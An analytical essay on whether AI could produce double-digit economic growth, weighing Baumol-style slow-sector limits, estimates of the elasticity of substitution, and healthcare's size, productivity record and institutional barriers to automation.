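The two studies' estimates differ partly because they make different comparisons. Nordhaus compared growth under the initial mix of industries with growth under the final mix. Duernecker and colleagues compared growth under the initial mix with actual growth, which gives a smaller effect. They also adjusted hours for workers' skills, and their period includes recent decades in which the effect was weak. The loss in TFP growth peaked at 0.48 points a year between 1979 and 1989 and was only 0.13 points between 2009 and 2019. In the 1970s, shifting shares seem to have raised labour productivity growth by 0.2 points a year, which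 Duernecker and colleagues tentatively attribute to the oil shocks.

Bad measurement of services may exaggerate the effect. In the same data, measured productivity in restaurants and bars fell by 0.5% a year over the postwar period, though cooks and waiters probably did not become steadily worse at their jobs. Measured productivity falls if expensive restaurants replace cheap ones and statisticians count the additional staff but not the better meals.

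Europe seems to have lost more. Separate work by Duernecker found that the move into services since the 1970s strongly reduced productivity growth in most European countries, because services with stagnant productivity expanded there. The size of the Baumol effect therefore depends on which services grow as well as how much services grow in total.

An economy transformed by AI could lose much more than a quarter of a point of growth a year. Over the postwar period, labour productivity grew about 2.1% a year in goods production, 2.4% in the faster services and 0.3% in the slower ones, a gap of about two points. In the main example the gap is nineteen points, so shares shift roughly ten times as fast, and the loss reaches 3 points a year after one decade and almost 11 after three. Duernecker and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller over the next seventy years than over the past seventy,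 but they assume that each sector keeps improving at a rate taken from its past.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) make the clearest recent case against very fast growth, although they expect AI itself to advance very quickly. They respond to predictions such as the 10% to 15% a year suggested by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, but they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

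Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in fifteen years is predicting growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. The main example also starts at 16.6%, but growth fades, so output rises only 7-fold in fifteen years and 23-fold in thirty. They add that a slow start requires faster growth later. If the economy grows at 2% for the first five years, it has to grow at 6.1% for the next ten to double in fifteen.

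Thinking in levels is a good defence against careless forecasts, but it shows only that most people find a tenfold rise hard to believe, not that one is impossible. Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows it. In a textbook growth model with a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less than the one before. If machines can do the workers' jobs, the gains stop shrinking, and growth can explode.

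Their objection is that such models need five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

The second assumption is a broader form of the slow-sector argument. It covers messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, whose value depends on who provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that people will devote a growing share of their spending to relational goods once they have met their basic needs. If he is right, the slow sector's share could grow because of rising incomes as well as rising relative prices, and the share formula above would understate the shift.

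Even so, a healthcare-sized slow sector would not prevent double-digit growth within the period Moll and Imas discuss. Fifteen years into the main example, the share of spending outside healthcare has fallen from 82% to 56%, but growth is still 11.6%. The second assumption could rule out such growth by itself only if the slow sector were far larger. If it began at half of spending, growth would start at 10.5% and drop below 10% in the second year.

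The third assumption behind the CES calculations is that there will be enough demand for the additional output. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* examines who would buy that output if automation caused wages to collapse as a share of income, and whether firms that foresaw weak demand would keep investing. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes a related problem in which automation on a huge scale would raise the share of output that goes into investment, so the consumer market that ultimately rewards AI innovation could shrink. Either problem could slow growth even if no sector resisted automation.

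The first assumption looks the most doubtful. For the whole economy to grow 10% a year while healthcare productivity grows 1%, productivity everywhere else has to grow about 12%. Among the 37 American service industries that Duernecker and colleagues list, productivity grew fastest over the postwar period in pipelines (5.5% a year), broadcasting and telecommunications (4.7%), and air transport (4.5%). Even the 4% to 5% baseline would require productivity in nearly the whole economy to grow about as fast as it did in those three, unless AI also added to the labour supply. But none of those industries had machines that could do most human work, so their record is weaker evidence about AI than about ordinary technology.

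Fast growth may be more likely than a list of five required assumptions suggests. The assumptions are not independent, since AI that could quickly automate most of the economy could probably automate much of research too. The fifth may not be necessary for a short burst of growth, because a tenfold rise in productivity outside healthcare within ten years would bring growth of nearly 18% a year, whether it came from new inventions or from the rapid spread of existing ones.

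Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side wins unless US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20%. Taking it implies only that Moll thinks the chance is lower than that, which is a much weaker claim than "extremely unlikely".

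## Estimating substitution: the number on which the answer turns

Charles Jones co-wrote two papers in 2026 that use different values of σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5. If healthcare is the only slow sector and workers are free to move, the ceiling on output is 11.6 times today's level with σ at 0.3 and 31 times with σ at 0.5. But both papers use σ to describe substitution between tasks, and the ceiling set by a slow sector depends on how readily its customers substitute other goods and services for what it produces.

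### What σ should measure

Suppose physiotherapy becomes more expensive while AI makes most other things cheaper. Some patients will switch to a phone app that checks their exercises. Others will put up with a stiff shoulder and spend the money on a holiday. Both responses count as substitution, as do replacing a tutor with software and furnishing an old flat instead of building a house. In healthcare the buyer is often an insurer or a government, so σ also reflects what it will pay for.

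When the relative price of healthcare doubles, relative spending on it also doubles if σ is zero, but rises by only 41% if σ is 0.5 and 11% if σ is 0.85.

To measure σ directly, an economist would have to identify a change in healthcare prices that was unrelated to demand, then follow buyers long enough for them to find alternatives. The most widely cited estimates of σ come from studies of other questions.

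### Machines in place of workers

Economists have published thousands of estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A typical study measures how far firms shift towards machinery when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They concluded that three problems had inflated it: publication bias, comparisons between countries, and models that left out how firms choose their capital. After they corrected for these problems, the average fell to 0.3.

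Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, reviewed 2,419 US estimates and arrived at a range of 0.45 to 0.87. They found that the results depended mainly on how each study modelled technological change. Modelling it is hard because wages and technology tend to rise together, and either could explain why a firm buys more machines. Jones and Tonetti also cite recent estimates by Oberfield and Raval (0.5 to 0.7) and Young (0.4 to 0.5).

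These figures are all below one, but they describe firms' choices between machines and workers, not customers' choices between products. A hospital might easily replace its radiographers with machines even though its patients have no substitute for the hospital. If staff were easy to replace, healthcare would be less of a slow sector, but we still wouldn't know how customers would respond if it stayed slow.

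The estimates also come from older kinds of machinery. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI in developing economies, notes this about the estimates it uses. A system that can do a whole job may replace a worker much more readily than a lathe or a forklift does. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) discuss a case from Nordhaus in which AI raises the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. Building more machines would then be enough to keep the economy growing, even without new inventions or a larger population.

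### Tasks and occupations

Jones and Tonetti use estimates of the capital-labour elasticity to put an upper limit on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If machines did a fixed set of tasks and people did the rest, a firm could respond to higher wages only by using relatively more of the tasks that machines do, so the capital-labour elasticity would equal σ. Real firms can also switch tasks from people to machines, so the measured capital-labour elasticity should be higher than σ.

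This is a good argument for a σ below one, but a weaker one for 0.3 in particular. If the true capital-labour elasticity is 0.3, as Gechert and colleagues suggest, σ between tasks should be below 0.3. If it is 0.5 to 0.7, σ between tasks could be 0.3, but also 0.1 or 0.5.

Korinek and colleagues take their value of 0.5 from a 2019 study by Humlum, who estimated substitution between three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates, including some based on occupations, are above one. They also apply the value to substitution between single performances of a task, such as one contract review by AI and another by a lawyer. An estimate from three occupational groups is weak evidence for substitution at such a fine level.

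Substitution between tasks is probably harder than substitution between products. A surgeon cannot make up for a missing anaesthetist by operating more, but a household can spend less on surgery and more on other things. So a σ that is right for tasks may be too low for a slow sector.

### Food, goods and services

Studies of structural change, the long shift of spending and jobs from farming to manufacturing to services, come closer to measuring what customers do. *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) fitted a model of household demand to American spending and prices from 1947 to 2010. The best-fitting σ was 0.85 when they sorted consumption by the products that households buy, but 0.002 when they sorted it by the industries that add the value.

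For example, the first method counts the whole price of a cotton shirt as spending on manufactured goods, while the second divides it between the cotton farm, the factory and the shop. The first method also puts supermarket food and restaurant meals, which are close substitutes, in different sectors, so it picks up switching between them. The second misses most of that switching because it counts the farm produce in both as agriculture. Over the whole period, the quantities of manufacturing and services in the value-added data grew at almost the same rate even though their relative price changed substantially.

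People can still replace one thing with another when σ between such broad sectors is near zero. Herrendorf and colleagues give the example of going to a film instead of a football match. Each combines a building with the work of entertainers, so a customer can switch between them without changing the mix of goods and services.

In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) estimated σ using American household surveys from 1999 to 2010. Local prices can rise because local demand has risen, which would distort the estimate, so they predicted each household's prices from those in other regions. They also separated the effect of income from that of prices. Their estimates ranged from 0.20 to 0.33.

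The same authors then studied how employment shifted between sectors in 39 countries after the Second World War. They estimated σ at 0.57, or 0.50 after allowing for trade, with wide margins of error. For the rich countries in the sample, the estimates were only 0.25 to 0.35, close to the American household figures. The higher average may therefore be due more to the poorer countries than to people substituting more when they have decades to adjust.

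The table applies a range of these estimates to healthcare, assuming an initial share of 18% and no improvement in healthcare productivity. In the first two columns of results, productivity rises tenfold everywhere else. All results are multiples of today's output.

| Source of σ | σ | Tenfold, workers move | Tenfold, workers stay | Unlimited, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrendorf and colleagues, value added | 0.002 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
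| Comin and colleagues, US households | 0.26 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Jones and Tonetti, tasks | 0.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 11.6 |
| Korinek and colleagues, tasks | 0.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 31 |
| Comin and colleagues, 39 countries | 0.57 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 54 |
| Herrendorf and colleagues, final spending | 0.85 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 92,000 |

If the tenfold rise took ten years and workers could move freely, the economy would grow by between 14% and 20% a year across this range of σ. If workers could not move, growth could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20% a year. Better estimates of σ would therefore be most useful for forecasting the effects of changes too fast for workers to retrain, or of gains much larger than tenfold.

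None of these estimates is for healthcare alone. Comin and colleagues' services category puts health together with housing, restaurant meals and television subscriptions, some of which AI might make much cheaper. Switching between services could make the relevant σ higher than their figures suggest. But σ for healthcare could also be lower, because surgery for a broken hip has no substitute as obvious as home cooking is for a restaurant meal. A σ of about 0.5 seems a reasonable central assumption for a slow sector defined by what households buy, with 0.3 and 0.85 as alternatives worth testing.

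### What happened to computers' share of income

Jones and Tonetti also support a low σ with evidence from computers. In the late 1990s, income from owning computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of all income in American private business. Since 2000 that share has fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. When σ is below one, a rapidly improving input can earn a smaller share of income because its price falls faster than its use grows.

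The economist Diane Coyle makes a similar argument about older technologies in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Electricity generation is only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, although the modern economy could not exist without them. She expects AI's share to shrink in the same way as it becomes cheap. But a small share today does not show that σ is below one, since the share might always have been small. Computers are better evidence because their share fell as they became cheaper.

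But the share fell surprisingly little. Suppose computing became ten times cheaper relative to other inputs after 2000, which is probably an underestimate. If σ were 0.3 and computers had taken on no new tasks, their share would have fallen from 4.3% to about 0.9%. A fall to only 3.0% would imply a σ of 0.84.

New tasks can explain the difference. Computers took on more work, and each additional task raised their income share, partly offsetting the effect of lower prices. The true σ could therefore be well below 0.84, but the income share cannot show how far below without a separate measure of the new tasks. The share's rise in the late 1990s also suggests that new uses can outweigh falling prices for years.

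The computer test is an even weaker guide to AI that replaces workers, because such AI would take over new tasks. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve at the tasks they already perform and also take over others. The Baumol effect of better machines lowers capital's share of income, but the spread of automation raises it by more, even when tasks are complements, and capital eventually performs every task. AI could follow the same path as computers in work that software already does, and its share of income could still grow as it moves into nursing or construction.

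### Why richer people may spend more on health

Rising incomes can also increase a slow sector's share of spending. The size of this effect depends on the sector's income elasticity, which is the percentage by which spending on it rises when people become 1% richer and prices stay the same. If the elasticity is above one, the sector's share grows.

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that healthcare is such a good. American health spending rose from 5.2% of total resources in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. They explain the higher spending as a sensible response to higher incomes. A third car adds little for someone who already has two, but an extra year of life gives that person more time to enjoy everything they own.

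In the simplest version of their model, a person's lifetime wellbeing is the number of years they live multiplied by their wellbeing in each year. The best division of spending is then

health spending ÷ other spending = health elasticity ÷ consumption elasticity

The health elasticity is the percentage gain in life expectancy from 1% more health spending. The consumption elasticity is the percentage gain in yearly wellbeing from 1% more spending on everything else. If these are 0.1 and 0.5, the best share of spending for health is 17%. If rising incomes halve the consumption elasticity and the health elasticity stays at 0.1, the best share rises to 29%.

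This mechanism doesn't depend on the price of healthcare, so healthcare's share can rise even if σ is exactly one. Using a fuller model, they projected that the best health share would probably exceed 30% by mid-century. That is an estimate of what a society ought to spend, though, and it depends on medicine continuing to lengthen lives. If nobody could live past 100 however much they spent, the share would eventually stop rising.

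In *Income and Health Spending*, Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2013) used changes in oil prices between 1970 and 1990 to test whether rising incomes explain healthcare's growing share of GDP. When oil became more expensive, incomes rose most in the parts of the American South with large oil reserves. Hospital spending there rose by about 0.7% for each 1% rise in income, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.1%. At 0.7%, higher incomes would have slightly reduced healthcare's share. Even at 1.1%, they would explain at most half a percentage point of its 11-point rise between 1960 and 2005.

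This is strong evidence against a large income effect within a region, but it could miss the effects of a whole country getting richer. Companies may invent expensive treatments in response, or the government may expand public insurance, and both would affect regions with and without oil. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that these effects are unlikely to be large, but cannot rule them out. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) assumes an income elasticity above one for healthcare, which looks too confident.

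Comin and colleagues do find large income effects for services as a whole. An average American household's spending on services rises about 1.2% for each 1% rise in its total spending. Across the 39 countries they study, income effects explain over 73% of the within-country employment shifts that their model predicts.

The effect on growth would probably be moderate. If σ is one, and healthcare starts at 18% of spending with an income elasticity of 1.2, its share would reach 29% by the time people are ten times as rich. With productivity growing 1% a year in healthcare and 20% elsewhere, overall economic growth would slow from 16.6% to 14.6%. If the income elasticity were instead 0.7, the oil study's central estimate, healthcare's share would fall to about 9% and growth would speed up.

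### Substitutes that do not exist yet

Every estimate of σ comes from choices among products that people could already buy. Polio vaccination largely ended the need for iron lungs, and no study of how hospitals responded to the price of iron lungs could have predicted that. Many patients would gladly replace a series of appointments with a preventive drug or a home monitor that kept them just as healthy.

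AI could speed up the search for such products. If these products eventually replaced a third of the care that staff now provide, the non-automated share would fall from 18% to 12%. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, the ceiling would then rise from 31 to 69 times today's output. Even with σ near zero, it would rise from 5.6 to 8.3 times.

Jones and Tonetti treat new methods as improvements to old tasks. Farmers once tilled soil by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The task is the same, but the equipment is more productive. By that reasoning, a drug that replaces an operation makes healthcare more productive and leaves σ unchanged. Trammell and Korinek, writing about capital and labour, allow the elasticity itself to change. Either approach can be reasonable, as long as forecasters don't count the same drug as both a productivity gain and a change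 in σ.

New products could also fail to replace much care. A patient may want a nurse's company as well as an accurate dose of medicine, and a machine that provides the dose does not reduce the demand for company. Coyle predicts that people will value human relationships more as machine output becomes almost free. If so, σ could fall over time, because buyers would accept machines for the easily replaced parts of a service and then spend most of their money on the rest. We cannot tell from the historical estimates which tendency will be stronger.

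### Common errors

Herrendorf and colleagues warn against taking σ from one kind of data and the slow sector's share from another. Healthcare's 18% is a share of spending, which includes drugs and scanners that other industries make. Combining it with the value-added σ of nearly zero treats those drugs and scanners as if AI could not make them cheaper, which makes the ceiling too low. Combining a value-added share with the spending σ of 0.85 makes the ceiling so high that the slow sector seems irrelevant.

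A model without income effects predicts that people buy relatively less of whatever becomes relatively more expensive. But since 1947, services have become more expensive relative to food, and American households have bought more of them relative to food. Such a model can match the shares of spending and still get these quantities wrong. Adding an income effect to a σ estimated without one may also count the same shift in spending twice.

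A forecast that uses a capital-labour elasticity to describe how customers substitute will usually apply the same σ to surgery, restaurant meals and legal advice. Its results will not change if customers find a good alternative to one of these, even though that could remove the constraint on growth altogether.

Counting a new product twice overstates the economy's prospects. If new products replace a third of care and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 when a forecaster treats them as a 50% rise in healthcare productivity, and 69 when they are treated as a cut in the non-automated share. A forecaster who does both counts the products twice and gets 104.

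## Examining healthcare: its size, its record and what AI can take over

The calculations so far put healthcare at 18% of the American economy, with productivity growing 1% a year and no help from AI. The 18% figure is reliable but easy to misuse, the 1% figure depends on how one measures health, and the assumption of no help from AI is probably too pessimistic.

### How big the sector is

American health spending reached $5.3 trillion in 2024, or $15,474 per person, according to CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid insurance programmes. KFF's *Hospital Spending Accounted for 40% of the Growth in National Health Spending* reports that health spending rose from 15.5% of GDP in 2005 to 18.0% in 2024. CMS's latest projections, cited in the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, put the share at 18.7% in 2026 and 20.6%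 in 2034.

Other rich countries spend less. Health spending in OECD countries, most of which are rich, averaged 9.3% of GDP in 2024 (OECD, 2025). NationStat's *Countries ranked by Current health expenditure (% of GDP) (2024)* lists Germany at 12.3%, France at 11.5% and the United Kingdom at 11.1%. If healthcare were the only slow sector, the non-automated share (f) would start near 0.12 in those three countries.

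The American sector looks much smaller when measured by value added. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Community Hospitals Labor Productivity* (2026) puts healthcare at 6.6% of GDP in 2023, although the sector provided 10.9% of payroll jobs. CMS counts everything that patients, insurers and governments pay for care, including drugs, scanners and insurers' overheads. Value added excludes what hospitals and clinics buy from other industries, such as electricity and catering. Hospitals account for 5.6% of GDP by spending but 2.3% by value added.

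The smaller figure implies a lower ceiling on growth because it goes with a lower elasticity of substitution (σ). If workers can move freely between sectors, a spending share of 0.18 and a σ of 0.5 limit output to 31 times today's level, while a value-added share of 0.066 and a σ near zero limit it to 15 times.

The jobs data also help us judge whether workers could move into healthcare quickly enough. In the main growth example, healthcare's share of spending rises from 18% to 34% in ten years and its share of workers rises with it, so the healthcare workforce would have to grow 6% to 7% a year. Labour input in health care and social assistance grew 2.5% a year from 2019 to 2024, among the fastest rates of any major industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026). Faster recruitment is surely possible if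 other industries are shedding workers, but the example requires more than twice the recent pace.

### Has healthcare productivity stalled?

Diaz (2026) headlined an article in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review "Healthcare productivity has stalled for 25 years." The official figures for hospitals are slightly worse. Output per hour grew 2.0% a year from 1993 to 2001, fell 1.5% a year until 2007, stayed flat until 2019, and then fell 1.2% a year until 2023. These rates imply that it was about 13% lower in 2023 than in 2001.

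The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures hospital output by counting overnight stays and outpatient visits, giving more weight to more intensive treatment. The Bureau suggests that productivity may have fallen because of better medicine rather than inefficiency. Patients who once stayed overnight now go home the same day, so those who still stay are sicker and need more staff. The Bureau also lacks the data to measure whether patients recover. A hospital that halved its death rate with the same staff and the same number of patients would record no productivity growth.

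Sheiner and Malinovskaya (2016), in *Productivity in the Health Care Sector*, describe three views of this record. Some people conclude that healthcare is technologically incapable of fast productivity growth. Others think it has improved a great deal but the statistics miss the improvement. Still others think the past hardly matters because healthcare has so much room to improve.

The best evidence that official statistics miss productivity gains in healthcare is *A Satellite Account for Health in the United States* (Cutler, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020). A satellite account is a set of statistics that supplements the national accounts. This one treats each disease as an industry, on the reasoning that patients care about their health and the bill, not about who treats them. The official accounts put pills and surgery in different industries, so if a new pill replaces heart surgery, the saving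 never appears as a productivity gain.

Cutler and colleagues followed spending and health for elderly Americans across 80 conditions from 1999 to 2012. They estimated that changes in treatment added about 1.7 years of healthy life at age 65. Valued at $100,000 a year, that gain is worth $170,000 per person, compared with about $58,000 in extra lifetime costs. By this measure, productivity grew 1.5% a year, while the official productivity figures barely changed over the same period.

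The results behind the average differ widely between diseases. Care for heart disease and strokes improved most, adding nearly a year of healthy life for about $5,000 in lifetime costs. Care for bad backs and joints became less productive, which NBER's *The Benefits of Recent Medical Treatment Changes Have Outweighed Their Costs* (2021) attributes partly to opioids. Studies of individual conditions are consistent with the account as a whole. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital productivity better than previously thought* reports that John Romley and his team studied Medicare patients in hospital with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia between 2002 and 2011. Productivity grew between 0.6% and 1.9% a year after the team adjusted for how ill the patients were and how well they did. Without those adjustments, it seemed to be falling for all three conditions.

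Ackley, Dunn and colleagues (2026) extend the method to people of all ages in *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector*, and their results show most clearly how far the verdict depends on assumptions. They estimate that an American born in 2000 could expect to use $512,877 of care over a lifetime. By 2019 the rising cost of treating each condition had added $160,607 to that, and life expectancy had risen by about two years. They reduce those two years to 1.4 because people spend some of the extra time in poor health. In their preferred case they then raise the figure to 1.8, because obesity and drug abuse have hidden some of medicine's gains.

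If a healthy year is valued at $150,000, the gain of 1.8 years is worth $273,000, and healthcare productivity grew 1.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, rather than the official 0.16%. The same formula gives growth of about 0.6% a year if a healthy year is valued at $100,000, and about 5% at $250,000. If the health gain is 1.4 years and each year is valued at $100,000, growth is about 0.2% a year, close to the official figure.

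Healthcare has probably improved by between 0.5% and 2% a year, and a much more precise estimate would require settling what a year of life is worth. The main growth example used 1% for healthcare productivity growth, which puts output after thirty years at 23 times its starting level. At the official rate of 0.16% it would be 19 times, and at 1.7% it would be 27 times. The dispute over measurement matters, but less than the choice of σ or whether workers can move.

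The satellite accounts show that medicine can improve, but they are weaker evidence that it can save labour. Most of the measured gain is longer life, which patients received while spending more, and much of the gain came from drugs made by other industries. AI that found better drugs would continue this pattern. To save labour, AI would have to free nurses to care for other patients, which medical technology has rarely done. Because GDP uses the official method, a large improvement in health could leave measured growth almost unchanged.

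### What AI does in practice

National accounts divide health spending by who provides the care. In 2023 hospitals received 31% of it, physicians and clinics 20%, and retail prescription drugs 9%, according to CMS's *National Health Expenditure (NHE) Projections 2024–33*. Forecasters need a division by task, and the only broad task with a well-known cost is administration. *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending* (Sahni, Stein and colleagues) cites an estimate that administration takes up nearly 25% of spending. This spending is spread across hospitals, clinics and insurers, so it overlaps with the shares above.

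Within healthcare, AI has spread furthest in administration. McKinsey's *The health system CEO imperative* lists the uses that have had an effect so far: medical coding (turning a treatment into billing codes), appeals against insurers' refusals, and "ambient listening", in which software follows a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. According to the paper, AI has not yet transformed health systems' results. HIT Consultant (2026) reported in January that, according to McKinsey, over 10% of American physicians were using such note-taking software.

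Time saved on notes leads to more treatment only if the doctor uses it to see more patients, which requires a free room and probably a nurse. If a doctor who works ten hours a day saves one of them and goes home early, output per hour rises 11%, but patients get no more care and insurers pay no less. If the doctor spends longer with each patient instead, care may improve, but the improvement doesn't appear in official statistics. Doctors disagree about which will happen, and the argument centres on payment incentives, according to Health Data Management's report from an industry conference, *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (2026). Some want the gains as higher pay, according to Hughes's *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (2026).

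**Diagnosis and advice.** More than 65% of physicians in the survey that Hughes describes use AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on another survey, which found a surge in use during 2026. Many doctors now consult AI when reading medical literature and making clinical decisions, even though they worry about its accuracy. These surveys measure how often doctors use AI, not how much of their work it replaces, and a doctor who checks every answer may save no time.

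*Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Healthcare Value Chain* (Dranove and Garthwaite, 2022) considers what AI could replace by dividing a physician's work into two steps, gathering information from the patient and using it to choose a diagnosis and a treatment. If the information is purely physical, such as a blood sample or a scan, a technician could do the first step and software the second. If it comes from conversation and observation, better software makes people who are good at talking to patients more valuable. Those people might be nurse practitioners in shop-front clinics instead of physicians. Using nurse practitioners this way would lower costs even if every patient still saw a person.

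**Prescribing.** The spending category for retail drugs mostly covers the drugs themselves, while the physician's fee covers the work of choosing them. Choosing a routine drug is technically similar to giving advice, since both involve matching a patient's record to known treatments. The obstacle to automating it is mainly legal, because a prescription normally needs a licensed professional's authority. Even if an AI system can recommend the right blood-pressure tablet, a person still has to approve it, and the time this takes limits how many patients the system can serve.

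**Procedures and hands-on care.** The clearest gains for surgery are in organising it. Sahni and colleagues describe a regional hospital whose operating rooms looked fully booked but were in use only about 60% of the time. An AI scheduler increased the open time in the schedule by 30%, so urgent patients could have their operations sooner, without changing how the surgeons operated. Once its rooms are full, a hospital needs more surgeons, or machines that can operate, to make further gains. Automating the washing, lifting and feeding of patients would need capable robots. This work most resembles Baumol's horn quintet, and the spending statistics do not show how much it costs.

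### From 5–10% savings to warnings about higher costs

Sahni and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of what AI could save in healthcare, for a conference in 2022. They examined possible uses in hospitals, physician groups and private insurers, then scaled the results up to the whole country. They estimated that technology that existed then could, within five years, save 5% to 10% of health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars, without reducing quality or access. Three of the four researchers were McKinsey consultants, and they warned that much of their evidence came from experience with clients instead of controlled trials.

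These savings are small by the standards of the growth debate. Saving 5% to 10% of healthcare spending, which is 18% of GDP, would produce a one-time gain of 0.9% to 1.8% of GDP. Spread over five years, the savings would raise healthcare productivity by 1% to 2% a year, which would be excellent by the official record but far too slow to matter in an economy growing at 15%. The estimate also excluded generative AI, so it is now a poor guide to what is technically possible.

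Later assessments focus less on how much AI could save than on whether anyone has an incentive to make those savings. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, concludes in a report that AI is on course to make American healthcare more expensive and wasteful unless governments and industry leaders intervene. Owens (2026) summarises the report's reasoning in *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*: AI has spread fastest in billing and claims, where regulators do not block it and the software can earn money for its buyers.

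If a hospital uses software to find more items to bill, insurers respond with software that rejects more claims. Both sides then pay for computing, and no patient is healthier. The sector can spend heavily in this way for little return, even financially. LaPointe (2026), in *Hospitals write off $132B as AI fails to move the needle*, reports that hospitals are losing more to bad debt and write-offs despite investing billions in automation. Condon (2026), in *CFOs struggle to prove AI's value*, describes Deloitte findings that many hospitals cannot tell whether the investment pays because they have no mature way of attributing financial gains to AI. Rising write-offs have other causes too, such as patients who cannot pay, so they do not prove that the software has failed. But they suggest that forecasters should not assume AI will remove the administrative quarter of spending. Automation could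 make each claim almost free to process, yet hospitals and insurers could still spend as much as before on disputing claims.

### Licensing, liability and payment

PHTI believes that AI could let a country provide more care without employing more people. One clinician could watch over many more patients, and each additional patient would cost little. The obstacles it lists are mostly institutional. Existing rules don't settle who is liable when software makes a mistake, who must supervise it, or which tasks it may perform under laws that reserve medical work for licensed people. Standards of evidence are also underdeveloped, so the regulators who approve medical devices and the hospitals and insurers who buy them can't tell which products work. This last problem is partly technical because better trials would help solve it, but someone has to pay for those trials.

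Payment may be the hardest obstacle. Under fee-for-service, the most common American arrangement, an insurer pays a provider for each encounter with a patient. Suppose a clinic earns $100 for a follow-up visit, and an AI system could check on the patient at home for 50 cents. The clinic would lose $100 for each visit the system replaced. If the insurer instead paid $20 for every AI check, the clinic would gain by checking every patient every day, which would cost the insurer $7,300 per patient a year. For this reason, PHTI expects that paying for AI per use would greatly increase spending.

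Other payment methods avoid that problem but have their own, and no single method suits every use of AI. When an insurer pays a fixed sum per patient, clinics gain by using cheap software, but PHTI doubts that this gives them enough reason to pay the upfront cost of reorganising their work. Paying for results gives them a stronger incentive but requires agreement on how to measure those results.

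People can change these limits, so an economic model should treat them differently from a technical limit such as the lack of a robot nurse. A legislature could change a licensing rule in a year, whereas a robot nurse might take decades to develop. Governments also have unusual power over healthcare because they pay for so much of it. The federal government finances 31% of American health spending and state and local governments another 16%, according to the California Health Care Foundation (2026).

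### Do the barriers weaken as care gets dearer?

The case for thinking so is financial. Governments now pay for healthcare worth about 8.5% of GDP. In the main growth example, healthcare reaches 34% of spending after ten years. If governments kept paying the same share of healthcare spending, their bill would reach 16% of GDP. A licensing rule that costs little today would then be one of the most expensive policies in the country. The financial pressure would also be greatest when healthcare threatens to hold back growth, because care becomes expensive only if AI has made nearly everything else cheap.

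Robert Pearl, who ran the Permanente Medical Group from 1999 to 2017, thinks generative AI will probably first be used in medicine where shortages are most severe, such as in rural communities. He argues that AI-supported care will spread quickly once it shows better results at lower cost.

But American healthcare has already become much more expensive without giving up its protections, and doctors have defeated earlier attempts to let outsiders, and even computers, review their decisions. Dranove and Garthwaite recount these attempts. In 1972 Congress set up panels of local physicians to define good practice and punish doctors who departed from it. The panels rarely punished anyone, and their successors, created in 1982, did little better. Private insurers then went further, refusing to pay for a hospital stay if an algorithm judged it unjustified from the patient details a nurse had entered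 into a computer.

Doctors complained that the algorithms were opaque and ignored what they knew about their patients. In a 1998 survey, 60% of responding physicians reported serious problems with such reviews and limits on their decisions. Patients sided with the doctors, states passed laws exposing insurers to malpractice claims, and by the early 2000s insurers had stopped withholding payment from doctors who ignored the guidelines. Dranove and Garthwaite think AI poses the same threat to physicians. If a computer gives better advice than a physician, the physician becomes a technician who follows instructions. The average American physician earned nearly $350,000 a year in 2017. Higher health spending therefore gives payers more reason to remove a barrier, but it also means that the people defending the barrier have more income to protect.

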